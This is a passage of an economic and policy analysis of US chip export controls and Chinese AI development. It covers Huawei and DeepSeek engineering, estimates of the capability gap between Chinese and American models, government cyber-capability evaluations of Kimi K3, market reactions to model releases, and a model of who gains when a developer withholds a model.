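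An average like this can hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests from July 2026 in which British and American government institutes measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. In tests on 41 real software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A customer who loses access to a frontier model may therefore find a free replacement for most everyday work at once, but not yet for the dangerous abilities that make a government want to withhold it.

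## What chip controls have done to Chinese AI since 2022

Four years after the first chip rule, Chinese companies make AI chips in large numbers, but the chips are weaker than Nvidia's and there are too few of them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that domestic suppliers had nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that Huawei made about half of those sales. For 2026, Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, and a smaller rival, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips.

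Market share exaggerates how much Chinese chipmakers have grown. Suppose a country buys 90 chips from Nvidia and 10 from local companies. If a ban removes 75 of the Nvidia chips, the local share rises from 10 to 40 per cent even though local companies make no more chips than before. The production plans are better evidence of growth, though they are targets rather than deliveries.

On paper, Huawei's 950PR chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H200. Huawei announced the chip in September 2025 with a speed of about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H200. The 950PR's memory could deliver 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's 4.8. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Egypt Independent.

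Huawei partly makes up for this by wiring hundreds of chips into one system. These systems use more electricity for the same work, but China can supply it more easily than most countries, since it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Huawei has also made its latest chips more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software, which makes it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips.

### What limits Chinese chip production

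Chinese AI developers that turn to domestic suppliers "can't get the volume", the consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent. Chan thinks the main near-term bottleneck is the capacity to make advanced chips. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they print fine circuits with older equipment by exposing the same layer several times. Each exposure takes time and can go wrong, and small losses add up. If every extra exposure ruined a hypothetical 2 per cent of the chips, only about 55 per cent (0.98^30) would work after thirty extra exposures.

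The large Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, along with a network of factories linked to Huawei, aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. SMIC has begun testing China's first home-made deep-ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses an older technology. Chan expects the extreme-ultraviolet prototype in Shenzhen to take years to become a commercial product. In the Chinese state media article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), the industry analyst Xiang Ligang names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

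High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. South Korean and American companies make nearly all of it, and Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected memory, not processors, to limit how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2026. Huawei responded by developing its own memory for the 950PR, which helps explain how it could plan for 750,000 of these chips and why their bandwidth is low.

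The production bottlenecks are the clearest sign that the controls have constrained China. SMIC ordered an extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2018 and never received it, so it is fairly certain that Chinese factories would have such machines if they could buy them. It is much less certain how quickly China would have developed its own equipment without the controls. Chan says American restrictions under both Trump and Biden pushed China's existing chip programme "into high gear". He concludes that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

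### Why Beijing held back the H200

After the US government began considering H200 sales case by case in January 2026, it approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Chinese government then restricted the imports. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that officials had urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips instead. By July, Chinese officials were reportedly offering companies permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (running finished models for users).

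In early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, but then stopped shipping and had no plans to resume. Nvidia's interim chief executive didn't explain why.

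The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 chips, which came from two unnamed people, is too high.

If the estimate is right, Beijing gave up a moderate amount of compute. Smugglers are thought to have brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so another 600,000 H200s would have increased the total by about 30 per cent. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that equals ln 1.3 / ln 4 years of growth, or a little over two months. The gain would be smaller by November 2026, because China had more compute by then.

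Supporters of the controls see Beijing's refusal as evidence against Jensen Huang's argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Sales can't preserve that dependence if Beijing blocks the chips. Supporters can also point out that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, an H200 server with eight chips cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

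Critics reply that the controls turned Beijing against American chips, because Beijing had let Nvidia take at least 90 per cent of the market before 2023. But Chinese chips were much worse then, so Beijing had less to protect.

Chinese officials made an exception for training, letting in some American chips for work that Chinese chips do badly, while trying to reserve inference for Huawei and its domestic rivals. They seem to have accepted slower progress in AI models in exchange for a larger chip industry. This also makes H200 prices harder to use as a measure of how much American controls restrict supply, because Beijing now causes some of the shortage.

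### How DeepSeek worked around a slower chip

The October 2022 rule limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, as well as how fast it could calculate. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China. It did most arithmetic as fast as the original, but its direct links to neighbouring chips carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Nvidia could sell it to China until the October 2023 rule. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, which it released in December 2024 and then turned into R1.

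V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts. A router picks eight of these for each token, and one further expert handles every token. This is sparse activation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

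6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A model that used all 671 billion parameters every time would have needed 18 times as much arithmetic.

A drawback of sparse activation is that the experts sit on different chips, so each token has to travel to its experts and back. The H800 was slow at moving data between chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the chips would otherwise have spent about as long communicating as calculating. To reduce the delay, the engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate on some data while sending other data.

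DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An H800 can process twice as many of these per second, and each takes up half the memory. Shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, which can ruin a training run. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that one unusually large value didn't make all the others less precise, and added up the results at higher precision. In its tests, the model's training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

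The work on traffic between chips is good evidence that a control changed what Chinese engineers did, because a company with H100s would have had less reason to do it. The other techniques are less clearly a response to the controls, since Google researchers had published a large sparse model in 2017 and American companies also use low-precision arithmetic. Chan says efficiency is much more central to Chinese research "largely out of necessity", but that necessity comes partly from a lack of money. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

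### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, the company said turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

DeepSeek's chip-hour figure is plausible. The main training stage used 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 17 per cent of the H800's top eight-bit speed, which DeepSeek could have reached without secret chips.

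The dispute is mostly about what the $5.6 million leaves out. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. These estimates are consistent with DeepSeek's figure because they cover the whole company's equipment rather than a single training run.

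Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was generally better than V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Sonnet cost $30 million and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fourfold every year, a similar model would have cost about $11 million nine months later. DeepSeek spent about half that. This suggests DeepSeek was about six months ahead of the trend, or less if V3 was weaker than Sonnet. The engineering was impressive, but the saving was much smaller than the hundredfold one many people inferred by comparing $5.6 million with American companies' total budgets.

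Chinese developers may also have saved money by distilling American models. US agencies have accused six developers of distillation, but Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts don't think it alone explains the developers' progress.

### Did the controls make Chinese AI more open?

DeepSeek published V3's weights, as Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers do with many of their models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says the chip controls constrain the country "to some extent" and describes it as organised around open development. Chinese developers may release models openly because the country's companies and programmers want models that nobody can take away from them.

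Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for this effect on GitHub, a website where programmers share code in folders called repositories. To adapt someone else's code, a programmer first copies, or "forks", its repository. They counted weekly forks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

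For about five weeks before and after each event, the study measured how much forking differed from its level in the week before the event. It did this separately for activity linked to China and the United States, and for language-model repositories and all others. It then subtracted the American change from the Chinese one to remove anything that affected both countries equally, and subtracted the same difference for the other repositories to remove anything that affected Chinese programming in general.

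Weekly forks, or copies, of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository in the series linked to China, about one extra copy a week for every seven repositories. In the series linked to the United States, they rose by 0.012, about one for every 83. The difference was largest around the rules that directly restricted access to advanced compute.

The main weakness is how the study separates Chinese forks from American ones. It has no direct record of where each programmer was, so it counts forks up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study does too, its Chinese series covers 18 of the 24 hours, including the whole European working day and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise in forks, spread evenly over the day, would add three times as many to the Chinese series as to the American one.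 This alone couldn't explain a twelvefold difference, but many of the "Chinese" forks may have come from elsewhere.

Other events coincided with the rules. The week before the October 2022 rule was a national holiday in China, so forking would probably have risen afterwards anyway. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule. Comparing language-model repositories with others should remove most of the holiday's effect, but it can't remove the effect of a new language model. Washington may also tighten the rules when Chinese AI seems to be advancing, which is when programmers are most interested in it. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association, not a proven effect.

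Their other evidence shows a similar pattern:

- After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers published more, relative to American ones, on compressing models, running them cheaply and training them with less compute. The study's formula uses numbers of papers instead of shares, so a general boom in Chinese AI research would push these figures up too.
- Outside programmers often improved the published models. Among 1,981 open-weight models from the two countries, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially for small models.
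- Chinese and American researchers mentioned Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. American patents hardly mentioned them at all, perhaps because companies' lawyers prefer not to.

Beijing's "Internet Plus" strategy promoted open collaboration in 2015, long before the chip rules. Open release also makes commercial sense for a company that is behind, because customers who wouldn't pay for the second-best model may still use it if it is free. The controls may have strengthened a policy that would have existed without them. The Jin study also can't show whether openness made Chinese AI advance faster, since copying a repository isn't the same as building a better model.

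### What the controls did to companies

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, 2024). These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls didn't cover. They didn't replace them with new customers in the United States or friendly countries.

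Their share prices also fell more than the overall market's movement would predict, which reduced their combined value by about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell too. If they cut research as a result, the controls might also have slowed American technological progress.

This matters less for AI chips than for most products. For much of the time since 2022, Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill, so it could often sell elsewhere what it couldn't sell to China. Chips made specially for China were the exception. When Washington restricted one of these, the H20, in April 2025, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory.

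Jin and colleagues cite *Mapping US–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), by Han, Jiang and Mei, as evidence that restrictions encouraged Chinese companies to replace American technology with their own. That isn't necessarily progress, because a company that spends its research budget on copying something it used to buy may produce more patents without making better products. Nobody seems to have measured the most important effect, which is how much the controls sped up or delayed Chinese developers in reaching a given level of AI capability.

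### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the capability lag depend on what people measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Others report percentage differences in scores. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives a smaller one.

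| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier in hacking, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
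| ChinaTechNews.com | Chinese and American performance, June 2026 | 6 per cent |
| China Daily | Chinese and American performance, October 2026 | About 3 per cent |

Some of these figures suggest that China is catching up. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the 2026 figure is an improvement. Bloomberg Intelligence says the average over the previous year was 10 to 15 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* goes further, saying the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely".

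But a small percentage gap can hide a large difference in ability when a test is so easy that scores are already near the maximum. If one model gets 97 per cent of the questions right and another gets 94 per cent, the gap is only three points, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, although the result depends on the choice of tests.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how much the choice of tests matters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts the results that Moonshot itself published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. By that measure, it was close to the best American models.

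The British and American institutes found a much wider gap a week later, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on a target in their hacking tests, but it scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Kimi K3 completed the institutes' simulated break-in to a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

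These results are probably a better guide to the frontier than Moonshot's own list, because the tasks were harder and the institutes weren't selling the model. But the results cover only hacking, and Kimi K3's overall score comes from one set of 41 tasks. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

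None of these comparisons includes models that companies have not released. eWeek reported that Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models. Chinese companies release more of their strongest models than American companies do, so comparisons of public models probably understate the gap.

### Why the gap can't show whether the controls worked

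The effect of the chip controls is the difference between China's lag in AI today and the lag there would have been without them. People on both sides of the debate leave out this comparison and judge the controls by the lag itself. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Chris McGuire, the chip researcher at CFR, concluded in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the model wasn't competitive with the American frontier and that the controls were working. Critics point to a narrowing gap and conclude that the controls aren't working.

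Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese models were ten months behind in 2023 and seven months behind in 2026.

| Path | Lag in 2023 | Lag in 2026 | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10 months | 7 months | |
| Without controls, case A | 10 months | 3 months | Widened the lag by 4 months |
| Without controls, case B | 10 months | 9 months | Narrowed the lag by 2 months |

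The observed lag shrinks by three months in both cases. In case A, China would nearly have caught up without the controls. In case B, the controls helped China. Data on the lag alone, however precise, can't show which case is real.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China 15 per cent, a fivefold difference. Their data covered only a minority of the machines. If effective compute grows between fourfold and eightfold a year, China's lag should be between ln 5 / ln 8 and ln 5 / ln 4 years, or 9 to 14 months.

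The measured average of seven months is shorter than that. The leaks that Anthropic complains of could explain the difference, especially since figures that count chips by location don't include those that Chinese companies rent abroad in China's total. Unusually good engineering could also explain it. The calculation therefore suggests that something is offsetting part of China's shortage, but it doesn't show whether the controls caused the shortage.

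According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. Developers in Britain, France and Japan could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout that time but didn't reach the frontier either. Access to chips is therefore not enough by itself, and some of China's lag would probably exist without any controls. But none of these countries has as many AI researchers as China or as large a home market, so their results can't show how well China would have done with the same access.

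The early years are also a weak test of the policy. Chinese developers could legally buy the H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. They kept using the chips they already owned after sales ended, so the bans took time to affect the models they trained. A good team trained V3 on a slightly restricted chip, so its results don't show what that team could do without any new American chips. Later rules brought China closer to that position.

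A shortage may also affect users before it affects the best model a company can build. In July 2026, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to serve more customers, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. Its latest model was doing well, so a capability test would not have shown the problem. But a company that turns customers away has less money for its next training run, so the lag could grow later.

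By late 2026, several forecasters expected the gap between Chinese and American models to last or widen. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Tao cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027, because Chinese companies have less access to Nvidia chips and American companies are trying to stop distillation. Xiang Ligang also expects the gap to last "for quite some time", but blames the high cost of large training clusters.

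A nine-month lag would be only two months above the average since 2023 and well below the peak of 14 months. Beijing's limits on the H200, tighter American rules, less distillation and a shortage of money would all widen the gap at the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 wouldn't prove whether the controls had worked. The narrower gap in 2026 didn't prove this either.

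## How releasing a model raises demand for rival products abroad

Export controls limit what a rival country can buy, but releasing a model still changes what people there want, even if nobody there is supposed to use it. The American developer OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and never offered it in China. By June 2024, Chinese companies had built more than 200 large language models.

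A release can raise demand for rival products in four ways:

- Proof: the release shows developers and investors elsewhere that the product is possible and that people want it.
- Substitution: people who want the product but can't get it use a local one, which gives the local developer revenue and feedback.
- Infrastructure: new users need chips and data centres, whoever made the model they use.
- Dependence: a government sees its companies relying on a foreign supplier, worries about a cut-off and pays for a domestic alternative.

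More demand speeds up a country's AI progress only if its developers can use the extra revenue to build better models. A strong foreign model can also take customers from local developers.

### ChatGPT's effect in China

OpenAI and the Chinese authorities both kept the leading product, ChatGPT, out of China. OpenAI required early users to have a phone number and an internet address from a country it supported, and the authorities cracked down on foreign AI services.

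The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, 106 days after ChatGPT's release. *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, admitted the chatbot wasn't perfect and said the company was launching it "because the market demands it". Li showed recordings instead of a live demonstration, and Baidu's shares closed 6.4 per cent lower. In The China Project's *Baidu launches ChatGPT service but no one likes it*, the researcher Ilaria Carrozza said that ChatGPT had surprised Baidu and "sent them on a race to catch up quickly".

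This is good evidence that ChatGPT sped up the launch of Ernie Bot, but weaker evidence that it sped up development of the underlying technology. Li said Baidu had invested in the research for a decade, and the company released its first Ernie model in 2019.

Google also hurried out a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, although Americans could use ChatGPT freely. Showing that a product works can therefore start a race even where people can already use the original. ChatGPT sped up OpenAI's American rivals too, so it could have sped up AI development everywhere without narrowing the gap between the two countries.

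By March 2024, Chinese authorities had approved 117 of the country's models for public release, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI’s ban on Chinese access to ChatGPT to spur growth* (2024). ChatGPT's absence can't explain by itself why China produced so many models so quickly, since OpenAI also excluded Russia and Iran, and neither has produced a model near the frontier. China also had large technology companies, many researchers and a huge market.

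At first, many Chinese users seem to have found ways around OpenAI's block instead of settling for a local product. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's style, including its frequent use of words such as "delve". They applied it to the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post before journal publication. By August 2023, scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 per cent of preprints, and use was 7.7 per cent higher in the countries OpenAI excluded. More than 80 per cent of the preprints from those countries came from China.

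The difference appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, so Chinese chatbots are an unlikely explanation. Scientists whose first language isn't English have more reason to use ChatGPT, but Bao and colleagues also found higher use in excluded countries when they compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. The result may not apply to ordinary users, because scientists may be better than most people at getting around a block.

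A short ban may not make people switch to rival models. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of how the ban affected programmers, checked whether they had moved to other general-purpose models and concluded that such switching didn't explain its results.

In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed users in China to say that from 9 July it would do more to block them from its API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. NDTV carried OpenAI's explanation that it was blocking traffic from regions it didn't support. Chinese developers responded within days:

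- Zhipu announced a "special house-moving plan" and offered OpenAI's customers 150 million free tokens, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024).
- Baidu offered extra tokens to match each customer's use of OpenAI.
- Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens.
- Baichuan, a start-up, promised that switching would take as little as five minutes.

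Zhou Hongyi, whose company Qihoo 360 also develops models, said the block would "only accelerate" the Chinese industry. The offers show that Chinese companies badly wanted OpenAI's customers, but they don't show how many switched. Chinese companies had started rushing out models long before the block, and Baidu was already giving away its weaker ones in a price war. The block probably moved some paying customers to Chinese suppliers, but those suppliers already existed.

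Chinese scientists later turned to local models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers papers from 2023 to June 2026. Papers linked to China made up 38.9 per cent of the sample but accounted for 60.2 per cent of the growth in the use of open-weight models, and the growth was concentrated in Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen is free, so some of these scientists might have chosen it even with access to ChatGPT.

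### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

People tell a similar story about an earlier program, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. TVO's *China's Sputnik moment* uses the phrase for AlphaGo's May 2017 match against Ke Jie, the best Chinese player.

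AlphaGo wasn't for sale, so it could affect China only as proof of what AI could do. Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their 2016 peak just after it beat Lee Sedol, and Chinese military thinkers met that April to discuss the match's lessons for command. Beijing stopped the media from covering AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, perhaps to protect national pride.

But Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 document. Much of the plan's approach came from a 2006 science plan, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council acted. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, points out that ministries, cities and companies were already prioritizing AI. He sees the plan partly as the science ministry's attempt to regain control of the field.

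The timing also suggests that AlphaGo wasn't the only trigger. In July 2016, four months after Lee's defeat, the Chinese government announced 15 large research projects, and AI wasn't among them. It added AI in February 2017. In between, the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, which some analysts think the Chinese plan's drafters knew well. AlphaGo may have made officials more receptive, but American policy probably had at least as much influence on the plan.

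### Governments that fear dependence

The 2017 plan was also a response to China's dependence on foreign technology, which Beijing saw as a security risk, according to Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. In the plan, Beijing admitted that China was far behind in AI chips. Chinese AI companies now benefit from state investment funds, publicly financed computing centres and vouchers towards the cost of computing power. It is hard to say how much of this support resulted from American model releases, because Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency for years.

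Other governments have similar worries. Commey describes a June 2026 US national-security memorandum that directs agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling mission systems. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted a similar restriction that July. Such bans reserve part of the market for other suppliers, which may be American rather than local.

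Fear of dependence usually takes longer to act on than the other effects, because a government has to agree a budget and build data centres before anyone can train a model. A sudden loss of access, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, may speed up the response.

### How markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices give some idea of who investors expect to gain or lose from a release. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share price changes over a few days around the release of each model. Both Chinese models came close to the American frontier.

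| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

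The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by almost the same amount both times. But in 2025 the losses were concentrated among companies that supply computing power, while in 2026 the largest losses were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers of open-weight models.

Taboga attributes the difference to price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, a comparable reasoning model. R1's reported training cost was also very low. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed and sold Nvidia's shares.

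Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. It didn't set a low price for access. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the whole index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
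| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but completing the same tests with K3 cost only 29 per cent less. This is partly because K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the tests, about twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest model in the comparison.

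On this view, investors learned from K3's release that there was one more good supplier at existing prices. That was worst for companies that sold little except models, such as Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have cloud services, apps and millions of customers, and their shares hardly moved. Similarly, American developers sell a service that includes tools, technical support and legal guarantees, which don't come with downloaded weights.

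The explanation is plausible, but Zhipu and MiniMax had no share prices in January 2025, so R1 might have hurt them just as badly if investors had been able to trade their shares. Both releases also fell in earnings seasons. In July 2026, investors were already reassessing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga therefore warns that the figures aren't causal estimates. They aren't even upper limits on the effect, because other news could have offset part of a fall as well as added to it.

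K3 may also have sped up its American competitors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 came out, and it overtook K3 on the index. Some commentators think American companies hold back finished models to release in response to rivals, but there is no public evidence of this. If they do, a Chinese release may get an American model to customers sooner without speeding up its development.

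### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

In January 2025, investors bet that efficient models would reduce the demand for chips. Whether they do depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose a new method cuts the computing power needed for each token by a factor of r, and the price falls in proportion. If use grows by a factor of r^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, total demand for computing power changes by:

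r^ε / r = r^(ε − 1)

If r is 10 and ε is 0.7, demand falls by half. If ε is 1.3, it doubles.

Demand for AI models and chips rose after DeepSeek released R1. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Open-weight models gained most, but use of closed models from the four leading American developers also rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

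This shows that R1 didn't cause the collapse in chip demand that investors feared, but it doesn't show that R1 caused the growth. Companies were also starting to use AI agents, which consume many more tokens per task, and OpenRouter was attracting more customers.

The extra demand doesn't necessarily help the country the model came from. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, so most companies that want to use it have to rent computing power. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Moonshot was discussing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host K3 and pay Moonshot up to 30 per cent of the revenue. Under such a deal, a successful Chinese model would bring more business to American data centres. Moonshot itself was so short of computing power that it had to turn away new subscribers.

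### Who finds a substitute when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model also creates demand for rivals, because the people who can't have it look for something else. Commey's model of who waits longest for a substitute has four kinds of actor:

- a laboratory with a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence;
- sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, who can steal, copy or buy a substitute;
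- opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get;
- defenders, such as the many people who maintain software.

The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. The model ranks these options by their benefits to society minus the harm from attacks and from being unable to recall published weights.

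Each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, λ a year, whatever the other groups do, and a substitute is either adequate or useless. The extra capability a group has after t years because of an immediate release is:

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. With the same baseline rates as before (0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders) and q set to 1 for both, release adds 0.39 for the adversaries after a year and 0.50 for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so for them it adds nearly 1. Release therefore helps defenders more than it helps spies, but it may help amateur criminals most of all.

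The best option depends on the assumptions. With the baseline assumptions, a head start for defenders is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and release with almost no safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with a narrower range of values and in 32.3 per cent with a wider one.

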